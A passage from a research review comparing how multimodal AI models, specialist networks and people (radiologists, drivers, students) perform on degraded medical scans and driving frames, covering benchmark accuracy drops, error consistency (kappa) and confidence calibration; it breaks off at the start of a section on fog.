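That leaves open how much accuracy the radiologists would have lost. If they had also lost six points at the stronger severity, a model that lost six points would be as robust as they are. In the mammography study by Verboom and colleagues, radiologists' AUC stayed constant even on images of unacceptable quality, so the radiologists' loss here might be small, but that study used different images and a different measure. The radiologists' judgement that the images are readable also carries more weight for CT and MRI scans, which they read every day, than for skin photographs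 and tissue slides, which dermatologists and pathologists normally read.

### How much accuracy forty models lost

Liu and colleagues tested 30 general and 10 medical models, all from 2025 or earlier. The general models include OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The table shows the average published accuracy for each group.

| Models | Clean | Milder severity | Stronger severity | Drop, milder | Drop, stronger |
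|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial general (9) | 65.9% | 65.0% | 60.2% | 0.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Open general (21) | 58.6% | 57.3% | 52.8% | 1.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Medical (10) | 63.7% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
| All (40) | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |

Across both severities, accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on average, or 3.0 in the paper's own table, which weights each type of question equally. No model lost more than 8.6 points at the stronger severity, and three became slightly more accurate at the milder one. The most accurate model, InternVL3-78B, fell from 74.0% to 68.6%, which is still higher than 30 of the other 39 models scored on clean images. These average losses are too small to fit the phrase "severe accuracy collapse", which Liu and colleagues use on their project page. Some losses that the averages don't show were larger,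 such as the 8 points Gemini 2.5 Pro lost on images with simulated motion.

Liu and colleagues also describe a "cliff effect", in which accuracy hardly changes at the milder severity and then falls faster at the higher one. Two severities are too few to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradually steepening one. The study's design should also produce roughly this pattern, because the radiologists set the milder severity at a level that left the diagnostic features intact.

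The missing no-image score matters more. If the average model scored 40% without images, it would have kept 73% of its image-derived accuracy at the stronger severity, compared with 84% if it scored 25% (both no-image scores are invented). The radiologists removed questions that a reader could easily answer from the text alone, which should lower the no-image score, but a model may find cues in the wording that a radiologist doesn't notice.

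### What medical training changes

The similar averages for general and medical models could hide an effect of medical training, because the two groups contain different underlying models. Some of the medical models are based on general models that are also in the test. MedGemma is based on Google's Gemma 3, and Lingshu on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

| Model | Clean | Stronger severity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
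| Gemma 3, 4B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 6.9 points |
| MedGemma, 4B | 58.5% | 53.8% | 4.7 points |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 61.0% | 52.5% | 8.6 points |
| MedGemma, 27B | 54.9% | 49.2% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 57.2% | 50.7% | 6.5 points |
| Lingshu, 32B | 68.7% | 60.4% | 8.3 points |

Both sizes of MedGemma lost less accuracy on degraded images than the corresponding Gemma. Lingshu lost more than Qwen2.5-VL, yet was nearly ten points more accurate on the degraded images. So medical training didn't consistently reduce the drop, and a hospital choosing between these models would learn more from their accuracy on degraded images than from how much accuracy they lost.

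### Which degradations and questions cost most

Averaged over both severities, the forty models' scores fell by 2.0 points with changes in brightness or contrast, 3.0 with loss of resolution or blur, 3.2 with noise, 4.6 with simulated motion and 5.4 with artefacts specific to a type of imaging. Liu and colleagues suggest that models perform poorly on those artefacts because ordinary photographs, which make up much of their training data, don't contain them. That is plausible, but each category also covers different scans. More than half of the artefact questions use CT scans and none use X-rays, so part of the difference may come from how hard the original questions were.

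The "Motion" category is misleadingly named, because 91% of its images are just rotated. Rotation preserves nearly all the evidence in an image, so most of that performance loss is probably due to distribution shift. It is unknown whether radiologists would do worse on tilted scans, but they could rotate them back at a workstation.

Low accuracy can look like robustness because it has little room to fall. Among the question types, treatment had the smallest average drop, and Liu and colleagues call treatment planning the most resilient capability. But the models' average accuracy on degraded treatment questions was only 19.8%, and three scored zero. Only 148 of the more than 20,000 degraded questions are about treatment, and every printed treatment score is a multiple of 1/52, which suggests that each rests on as few as 52 answers.

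Such small groups can change which model ranks first. InternVL3-78B leads when every question counts equally, with GPT-5 about four points behind at the stronger severity. When the six question types count equally instead, GPT-5 scores 64.5% on degraded images and InternVL3-78B scores 39.3%, because GPT-5 is far better on the few questions about treatment, diagnosis and basic science.

Liu and colleagues tested models on the artificially degraded images in MedQ-Deg and on 2,000 images that were poor when taken. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. This supports using MedQ-Deg to compare models' accuracy on poor scans, but it doesn't show that real faults lower accuracy by the same amount as artificial ones. The study also reports that models remained too confident as their accuracy fell.

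### Weak artefacts and a normal-or-diseased decision

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) gave models the simpler task of classifying scans as normal or diseased. They used 200 images for each of three problems, half of them normal, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Weak artefacts left the images readable, but strong ones made them impossible to grade, so the researchers used the strong ones only to test whether models would detect the poor image quality.

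The models tested were GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024), Llama 3.2 11B (2024), MedGemma (2025) and BiomedCLIP (2023). The headline losses are percentages of each model's accuracy on clean images. The table converts these losses into percentage points, assuming they apply to the average accuracies, and compares them with the models' margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

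| Task | Clean accuracy | Reported change | Approximate drop | Clean margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour on MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 2.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Macular disease on OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 5.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Lung disease on X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 6.3 points | 10.4 points |

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image the layers of the retina. The 6.3-point loss on X-rays is similar in points to the loss in MedQ-Deg, but here it is about 60% of the models' margin over guessing.

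Some models were close to chance even on images without added artefacts. Llama labelled most of these images diseased and MedGemma labelled most normal, so both had an accuracy close to 50%. Cheng and colleagues sensibly left out the weakest models when they plotted the losses in accuracy.

The largest loss Cheng and colleagues highlight is BiomedCLIP's fall from 76.0% to 46.6% accuracy on chest X-rays with weak noise. Other artefacts appeared to help. Cropping raised the accuracy of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on brain MRI by 13.3%, to 73.9%, possibly because it removed empty background around the head. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer, and they think GPT-4o may have refused fewer questions about the altered scans.

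These changes are uncertain. Claude's gain, for example, is about 17 more correct answers out of 200, which is a little under two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, but the reported p-value is below 0.001. Cheng and colleagues resampled their results 1,000 times before running a *t*-test, and if the test counted each resample as a new observation, almost any difference would look significant.

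Prompt wording could matter more than image quality. On X-rays with simulated motion, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of the diseased cases when asked for only a category and 33.1% when asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most of that gap probably comes from extra refusals. The artefacts also affected the reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, MedGemma's explanation contradicted its conclusion on 20% of the original X-rays and 43% of those with weak motion.

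On X-rays, the Claude models caught more diseased cases after weak artefacts were added, although their overall accuracy fell. Diseased lungs often look whiter than healthy ones, so a model may mistake added haze for disease. A rise in the share of diseased cases caught can therefore be a sign of degradation.

Cheng and colleagues also used photographs of the retina that were of poor quality when taken. On the poor photographs that were still readable, MedGemma's accuracy at detecting diabetic eye disease was 41% lower than on good photographs, and its specificity was 77.5% lower. The good and poor photographs show different eyes, so image quality may not explain all of the difference. The study did not test clinicians or a classifier trained for these tasks. It cites earlier work in which some models matched junior doctors on certain tasks, but those results don't show how doctors would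 have done on these degraded images.

### Classifiers that give the same answer every time

BiomedCLIP is an image–text classifier, not a chat model. It turns the scan and each candidate label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list is closest to the scan's. Imam and colleagues tested four such models: CLIP (2021), MedCLIP (2022), BiomedCLIP (2023) and UniMedCLIP (2025). They compared these with their own RobustMedCLIP, a version of BiomedCLIP tuned on a tenth of the clean training images. The tests used ten image sets covering blood cells, breasts, lungs and two views of the retina, with seven corruptions at five severities.

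Several of the baseline models' answers hardly depended on the scan. On one set of 326 mammograms, UniMedCLIP scored exactly 39.57% both on clean images and under every corruption. That is 129 of 326, the score a classifier would get by always giving the less common of the two answers. Always giving the more common answer would score 60.43%. RobustMedCLIP scored 60.74% on clean images and averaged 60.64% on corrupted ones. It has the best corruption error of the five models on this set, but it may well have achieved this by giving the more common answer almost every time.

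The same thing probably happened with one set of retinal photographs. Giving the same answer for every photograph would score either 79.06% or 20.94%, depending on the answer. Under every corruption, CLIP and UniMedCLIP stayed within about a point and a half of the higher score, and BioMedCLIP stayed within a point of the lower one. Imam and colleagues instead describe all the models as relatively resilient on these photographs and suggest that the anatomy of the eye may offset the distortions.

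Corruption did lower RobustMedCLIP's accuracy where the model had learned to tell the classes apart. On retinal OCT scans, accuracy fell from 67.7% on clean images to an average of 48.2% on corrupted ones. On one set of chest X-rays, it was 87.0% on clean images and stayed at 86% or above with zoom blur or altered brightness, but fell to 40.8% and 37.8% with two kinds of noise. Giving every X-ray the same label would score 37.5%.

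Noise also caused BiomedCLIP's large loss on chest X-rays in Cheng and colleagues' study. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which tests how well models of this family match X-rays to their written reports, found noise the most damaging of four image changes. It also notes that some weaker models kept a higher share of their clean score under blur only because their rankings were unstable. In these results, noise is a particular weakness of image–text classifiers on chest X-rays. Noise did much less harm to the models in MedQ-Deg, but nobody has matched its severity across the studies.

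### Nodules missed on clean X-rays

A drop in performance on degraded images can mean little when a model already performs poorly on clean ones, as a result from August 2026 shows. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports that researchers at Kobe University in Japan gave 247 undegraded chest X-rays to six multimodal models from 2024 and 2025. Of these X-rays, 154 showed a single nodule, a small rounded spot that can be an early cancer. The researchers prompted five of the models for a concise report, and two radiologists judged whether each report mentioned a nodule.

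| Model | Nodules reported | False alarms on X-rays without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% | −1.7 points |
| RadVLM | 11% | 0% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8% | 11.8% | −4.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0 points |
| MedGemma-4B | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% | −3.7 points |

LLaVA-Rad found the most nodules, but it reported them slightly more often on X-rays without nodules than on X-rays with them. Only RadVLM and MedGemma did better than random guessing. Even if noise hid every nodule, the share that MedGemma finds could fall by only 5.2 points, and GPT-4o-mini could lose only its lucky guesses. Either model would then look more robust than a radiologist who found most nodules on clean images and some on noisy ones.

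The prompt did not mention nodules, so some models might have reported more of them if asked directly. The researchers did not test human readers or a system built to detect nodules.

### Answers that come from the report or from habit

A model in a clinic may get a written report along with the scan, and the scan then matters even less. *ModaLens* (2026) measured this on 3,199 chest X-ray cases, with one question per case.

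| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, report and question | 93.1% |
| Report and question | 91.3% |
| Question alone | 84.6% |
| Image and question | 77.3% |

Adding the image raised the model's score by 1.8 points when the model also had the report and lowered it by 7.3 points when it didn't. In a sample of 200 cases with reports, 195 answers stayed the same when a blank image replaced the X-ray. Even heavy noise on the X-ray would probably change few of those answers.

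The scan matters more in VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions that clinicians wrote. Across 52 of its questions, blur, noise and occlusion at their strongest changed 29%, 35% and 38% of the answers. Replacing the scan with a blank image also changed 38%.

Models can answer from expectation instead of the scan, just as they can answer from text. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), models do worse on scans of atypical anatomy than on scans of typical anatomy. To test whether image quality was the cause, the researchers lowered the resolution and contrast of all the scans and added noise, at three strengths. The gap stayed about the same at every strength, so image quality doesn't explain it. The models may be answering with the usual anatomy.

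The design of *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) could separate these effects better than most designs. It increases noise or blur on medical images in 14 steps, the last of which is an all-black image. Each accuracy curve therefore ends at a no-image score, a reference that MedQ-Deg lacks.

### Specialist networks and radiologists beside these models

None of the studies found tests a multimodal model and a classifier trained for the same diagnosis on the same degraded scans. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) comes closest. It applies 40 kinds of degradation across eight types of imaging and tests two segmentation networks, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, and five multimodal models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer MedGemma-1.5. But the segmentation networks outline structures while the multimodal models answer questions or write captions, so the two groups have no common score.

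Its results still show that the loss in performance depends heavily on the task. Models tuned to locate something in a scan lost more than 60% of their performance, while captioning models without such tuning lost less than 7%. As with street scenes, models have less room to guess when locating something than when describing it.

Two studies tested models on images that were already poor when taken. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, picked out poor chest X-rays from a large hospital collection and found that models' written reports were much worse on them. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* used smartphone photographs of screens showing bone tumours, with glare and interference patterns. Its model sometimes followed the written history and overlooked a soft-tissue mass 13 cm across. The study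 had no clean copies of the images for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the glare caused this or the model would have followed the history anyway.

No study found for this report compares radiologists with general multimodal models on degraded scans. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, three radiologists answered 80 questions on ordinary chest X-rays. Their majority answer was right 76.3% of the time, while Google's Gemma-4-26B, a general model from 2026, scored 69.0% on the 71 questions counted for it. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance. Individually, the radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, so even on clean images, whether the model outscores a radiologist depends on the radiologist.

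## Whether models fail on the images that people fail on

A person and a model with the same accuracy on foggy frames may fail on different frames. The best vision networks now recognise at least as many everyday objects in distorted photographs as people do, but their errors only loosely match people's. The evidence for multimodal models on driving and medical images is indirect.

### Equal accuracy, shared errors and shared cues

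Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different images. They can also fail on the same images while relying on different cues, or rely on the same cues and still differ in accuracy and errors. Suppose a person and a detector each find 80 of 100 pedestrians at night. If the person misses the ones in dark clothes and the detector misses the ones behind parked cars, their errors differ despite their equal accuracy. If both miss the ones in dark clothes, they make the same errors, but perhaps for different reasons. The person may rely on the outline of a body and the detector on the texture of clothing, and darkness hides both.

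Observers who rely on the same cue can also make different errors. Two radiologists may both look for white specks on a noisy mammogram, but the one who is quicker to flag them as suspicious will raise more false alarms and miss fewer cancers.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) conclude that two observers with the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove a shared strategy. As an analogy, they describe sorting programs that use different procedures but always produce the same result.

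Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compares two small multimodal models. SmolVLM2-500M captioned 92.2% of a set of photographs correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned 91.0%, under a lenient test that required a caption to share only one content word with the reference. Mild blur lowered each model's score by 3 points on a set of 100 images. But when Erol asked whether an object was absent from a photograph that did contain it, SmolVLM2 wrongly said yes every time, and Qwen2.5-VL did so 14% of the time.

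An alien error is a model's error on an image that people read correctly, or one that comes from a cue people don't use. Accuracy alone can't reveal such errors, so researchers have to compare the answers of models and people image by image.

### Error consistency

Error consistency (κ) measures how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. In this invented example, a person and a model each answer a question about the same ten foggy frames.

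| Frame (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

Both are right on six frames and both are wrong on frame 3, so the observed agreement is 7/10, or 0.7. The person's accuracy p₁ is 0.8 and the model's accuracy p₂ is 0.7. If their errors were unrelated, they would still often agree by chance:

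expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.7 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21.

A κ of 0 means that the observers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. A negative κ means that they tend to fail on different images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation for equally accurate observers: if one copied some of its results from the other and produced the rest independently, κ would be the share it copied.

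With only ten frames, one different error can change κ greatly. κ would be 0.74 if the model had failed on frame 7 instead of frame 5, and −0.32 if it had failed on frame 1 instead of frame 3.

Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw images at random from the real results, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and recalculate κ. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer. They also recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%, because κ becomes unstable when there are few errors to compare. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 however the other performs.

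Unequal accuracy also limits κ. In the example, accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 limit κ to 0.74, because the model makes three errors and the person only two. The accuracy gap is much larger in DriveBench, where people answered 14 of 15 perception questions correctly on clean frames. If GPT-4o got nine of the same 15 right, which is close to its overall accuracy of 59%, κ would be 0.19 if it also missed the one question that people got wrong, and −0.13 if it got that question right.

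### When people were far ahead

Early comparisons found that people classified distorted photographs much better than networks did. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people online to tell ten breeds of dog apart in blurred and noisy photographs. They showed the most distorted version of each photograph first and a milder one only after a wrong answer, so that nobody could recognise a dog from a clearer copy they had already seen. They tested three networks in the same way.

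People and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs, but people were far more accurate on distorted ones. Additional training on distorted photographs helped the networks but did not close the gap. Blur reduced people's accuracy more than noise did, while noise had the larger effect on the networks.

Dodge and Karam also counted how often people and networks mistook each breed for each of the others, and found little correlation between the two sets of counts. Under heavy distortion, networks without the additional training assigned most photographs to one or two breeds. The counts are by breed, so they don't show whether people and networks failed on the same photographs.

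Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected about 83,000 human answers on twelve kinds of image degradation. People were more robust to nearly all of them than three well-known networks were, and the networks' pattern of errors differed more from people's as the images became harder to read. Networks trained on one kind of degradation consistently beat people on that kind but did extremely badly on others.

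Dodge and Karam's retrained networks still performed worse than people. This may be because the networks had only 250 training photographs, and because the people typically took about six seconds over each photograph. In the 2018 experiments, people saw each image for a fifth of a second.

The 2018 study showed different images to different people, so it couldn't measure agreement image by image. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to experiments in which ten people had seen the same images. In one set of 1,280 images, each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. κ averaged 0.33 between two people on this set, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks therefore failed on largely the same images, while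 ResNet-50's agreement with people was only slightly above chance.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, then tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The best models now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but how closely their errors resembled people's depended on the alteration:

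- On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's.
- On the other twelve, including images with noise or low contrast, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

Dark streets and low-dose scans probably resemble noisy, low-contrast images more than they resemble sketches, so this result gives little reason to expect a more accurate model to fail on the same poor images as a driver or radiologist. With blur, model and human errors may become more alike as models improve.

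A model's training data also affected its errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text from the web, made some of the most human-like errors. Some multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5, use CLIP as their image encoder, so their errors may also be more human-like than those of older networks. But a large training set was not enough to make errors human-like. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but made errors unlike theirs.

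Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for these results. The gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between individual models could be due to chance.

### Students, networks and chat models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C around six distortions that are rare even in huge collections of web images, so that models couldn't do well merely because they had seen the distortions in training. The distortions are:

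- mosaic, which replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour
- vertical lines, which redraws the image as short, bent line segments
- glitch, which shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares
- geometric shapes, which covers the image with overlapping figures
- stickers, which covers it with patches of other photographs

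Li and colleagues had 19 students each classify 600 distorted images, giving 11,400 answers. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle. They received a small bonus for high scores. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models and gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a subset of 48,000 distorted images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion intensities. EVA is the vision network with the highest overall score.

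| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 53.4% |
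| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 67.5% |

Both chat models scored higher overall than the average person and slightly lower than the best human result, 55.2%. That figure is the average of the best human score on each of the six distortions, and it probably combines several people's scores, since each participant seems to have seen only two distortions. EVA scored well above 55.2% overall, but the best human scores on mosaic, vertical lines and glitch were still higher than EVA's.

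Gemini scored only 3 points higher than the average person overall, but 25 points lower on glitched images and 31 points higher on the checkerboard. A user who knew only the two averages could not tell which images to distrust.

κ between people and models ranges from 0 to 0.4 in the study's text but from 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The results table doesn't include κ for GPT-4o or Gemini, so readers can't tell where these chat models fall in either range.

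It is also hard to judge how low these values are, because only one person saw each image and there is no κ between two people for comparison. The κ of 0.33 between people in the 2020 study comes from different images, shown for a much shorter time. The study that reports these values gives no confidence intervals.

Pooling images distorted at different intensities may also have raised κ. Suppose two observers are each right on 95% of mildly distorted images and 15% of strongly distorted ones, and agree no more than chance within each intensity, so κ is 0 there. Pooling equal numbers of mild and strong images raises κ to 0.65, because both observers find strong distortion harder. The 2021 study avoided this by calculating κ within each condition and then averaging. Li and colleagues seem to have calculated a single κ for each model over all the human answers. If so, agreement on which images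 are hard at a given intensity is probably even weaker than the published values suggest.

Some evidence suggests that people and models used different cues. At the highest intensity, shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some networks succeed by using what remains of the background. They also report that when GPT-4o got a sticker image wrong, it had typically relied on the stickers' contents and missed the overall structure. In one mildly distorted mosaic, Gemini mistook a fish for a dog and described the dog's head and front legs. The printed examples are a selection, so they don't show how common such errors are.

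The participants were students naming everyday objects, and none of the distortions imitated fog or scanner noise. Radiologists have years of practice with noisy scans and may read them differently from students, so κ between models and radiologists could be quite different.

### Newer models, driving and medicine

Current multimodal models can describe clear scenes about as well as people. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on 200 images, half of them film scenes with complex social behaviour. They collected 20 human descriptions of each image, and other people voted for the best one. They then used software to measure how close in meaning the other descriptions, both human and model, were to the winner. The newer models scored about as high as the top-ranked people.

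Murlidaran and Eckstein tested whether people and models rely on the same parts of an image. They covered about a third of each image with a black mask, in one of three positions, and collected new descriptions from both. If covering the left side changes people's descriptions most and covering the centre changes a model's most, the two probably rely on different parts of the image. The newer models occasionally relied on different parts from people, though they made very few errors of any other kind.

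This test is coarse, because it uses three mask positions per image, and it doesn't measure κ. But it suggests how a current model could fail on a degraded image when people don't. Dirt on a lens could cover a region that matters to the model and not to people.

The driving and medical results so far are accuracies, AUCs, recall decisions and similar scores, not measures of error consistency, but they allow some cautious inferences about it. Blur made specialist networks worse at recognising malignant soft tissue lesions but hardly affected radiologists, so it must have caused errors in the networks that it did not cause in radiologists. In DriveBench, GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a clean frame, so its errors probably have little to do with which frames are hard to see, whereas people made clearly more errors when the frames were corrupted. Both results suggest low agreement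 between people and machines on degraded images, but neither measures how low it is.

### Whether mismatched errors show an alien process

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that people and networks very probably use different strategies, because two observers who used the same strategy would find the same images hard. Two people agreed on which images were hard well beyond chance, but a person and a network agreed barely more than chance would predict.

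The κ between two people was only 0.33, so it would be unfair to expect a model to reach 1. But the κ between the networks and people was 0.07, far below 0.33, and human carelessness can't explain the difference. Suppose two people see images in exactly the same way and would each be right on 80% of them, but each also clicks a wrong answer by accident on 5%. Their κ falls from 1 to 0.79. Between one of these people and a model that sees in the same way but never misclicks, κ falls only to 0.88. Accidental errors should therefore make two people look less alike than a person and a model, but the measured κ was higher between two people.

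Mistakes in the answer key don't explain low κ either, because they usually raise it. Geirhos and colleagues mention in their 2021 study that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Suppose two observers with unrelated errors are each right on 90% of images. If the answer key is wrong on 6% of the images, both observers will nearly always be marked wrong on those images, and κ rises from 0 to about 0.35. Broad categories prevent many such mistakes, since a poodle labelled as a terrier still counts as a dog. Driving questions are more prone to them, because *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports that many of the reference answers can't be inferred from the images. A high κ on such questions could come largely from the answer key.

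The task can also make observers look more or less alike than they are. Error consistency considers only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if a person calls a distorted fish a bird and a model calls it a dog, it counts them as agreeing. When there are few possible answers, two observers can even make identical errors without using the image. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to practically every perception question in DriveBench. A person who couldn't see anything through the fog and always guessed the most common answer would do the same, and the κ between that person and the model would be close to 1.

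Conversely, κ may be close to 0 on very strong distortions even for two observers who work in the same way. Observers who can't see the object have to guess, and if their guesses follow no pattern, they will be right on the same images only by chance.

Observers may also fail on different images because they received different information. If a model misses a distant pedestrian because software shrank the frame, people who saw the full frame would not make that error, but a person who saw the shrunken one might. Viewing time may also change which images people fail on. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, to make their vision more comparable to a network's single pass, and acknowledged that people might do better with more time.

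The argument that models and people use different strategies is strongest for the older networks, because the 2020 study compared them with people who saw the same images under the same conditions. It is weaker for the LAION-C models, which have no such human benchmark, although their success on almost completely covered objects also suggests that they use different cues. Nobody has yet measured κ for current multimodal models on foggy frames or noisy scans, so it cannot support the argument for them.

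Even then, a low κ would not show whether the observers differ in their input, the cues they use or how they decide when unsure. To find out, researchers have to change one of these at a time. For example, they could give people the shrunken frame, or blur only part of a mammogram, as Makino and colleagues did.

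## Whether each observer recognises that the image is unreliable

An observer that misreads a foggy frame does less harm if it signals that the frame is hard to read. It can name the degradation ("this image is foggy"), lower its confidence in the answer, or decline to answer. These are separate abilities. Some multimodal models can identify fog when asked, yet answer a driving question about the same frame as if the air were clear. Most of the models tested stay confident after their accuracy has collapsed, but several decline to answer when the question allows it. There is much less evidence about specialist networks and people, and no good reason to assume that people judge their own limits well.

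### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

An observer is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

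n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 75% in the first group and 60% in the second, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't show which answers to check because it is the same for all of them. The error-detection AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

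Researchers measure a multimodal model's confidence in three main ways. They ask the model to state its confidence as a number, read the probability it assigned to its answer (internal confidence), or repeat the question and check how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different results for the same image.

### Naming the corruption

Xie and colleagues asked DriveBench's twelve models directly about the corruption in a frame. For crashed cameras and lost frames, they sometimes asked how many cameras were affected instead. The averages in this table come from each model's published score.

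| Type of corruption | Average of 12 models | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-13B | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | 57% | 57% | 62% | 21% |
| Motion and zoom blur | 50% | 34% | 80% | 22% |
| Water or obstacles on the lens | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% |
| Transmission errors | 28% | 37% | 16% | 18% |
| Sensor faults | 27% | 44% | 24% | 9% |

The models did best on weather and blur, which are common in ordinary photographs and in captions. DriveLM, which was tuned for driving, did poorly on every type of degradation.

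LLaVA-1.5-13B scored highest at identifying motion and zoom blur, but it answers "going ahead" to DriveBench's perception questions whatever the frame looks like. Its ability to identify blur therefore doesn't affect its driving answers. The question that tests this recognition also presupposes that something is wrong with the frame, so a high score doesn't show that a model would mention the problem unprompted.

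In a second test, Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the driving question, for example by asking about important objects "in the snowy day". Averaged over the 15 corruptions, this lowered the accuracy of seven of the nine models by 4 to 20 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by nearly 20, while that of both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 changed by less than a point.

Xie and colleagues found more uncertainty in the replies, including one in which the model declined to judge an object's movement because of the camera crash. Such a reply counts as wrong, so the lower accuracy may reflect better behaviour. GPT-4o had scored as well on perception with a black image as with a clean one, so some of the correct answers it lost had probably been guesses. However, accuracy doesn't distinguish refusals from ordinary mistakes, and the longer question may also have caused some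 of those mistakes.

If GPT-4o was responding to what it could see, its accuracy should have fallen most on the frames that people found hardest, but this was only partly the case. Its accuracy fell by 13 points in darkness and 11 with lost frames, compared with 6 in rain and 7 with motion blur, where people still did well. But it rose by half a point with zoom blur, which had reduced people's accuracy to 40%. Mentioning fog in a question about a clear frame would show how much of the effect comes from the words alone.

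### Confidence in thick fog and in the dark

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured accuracy, confidence and how often models declined to answer on the same fogged images. They tested five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, on 1,000 everyday photographs. Each model had to choose which of four options named the object inside a red box. The researchers added the box after the fog, so it stayed visible however thick the fog became.

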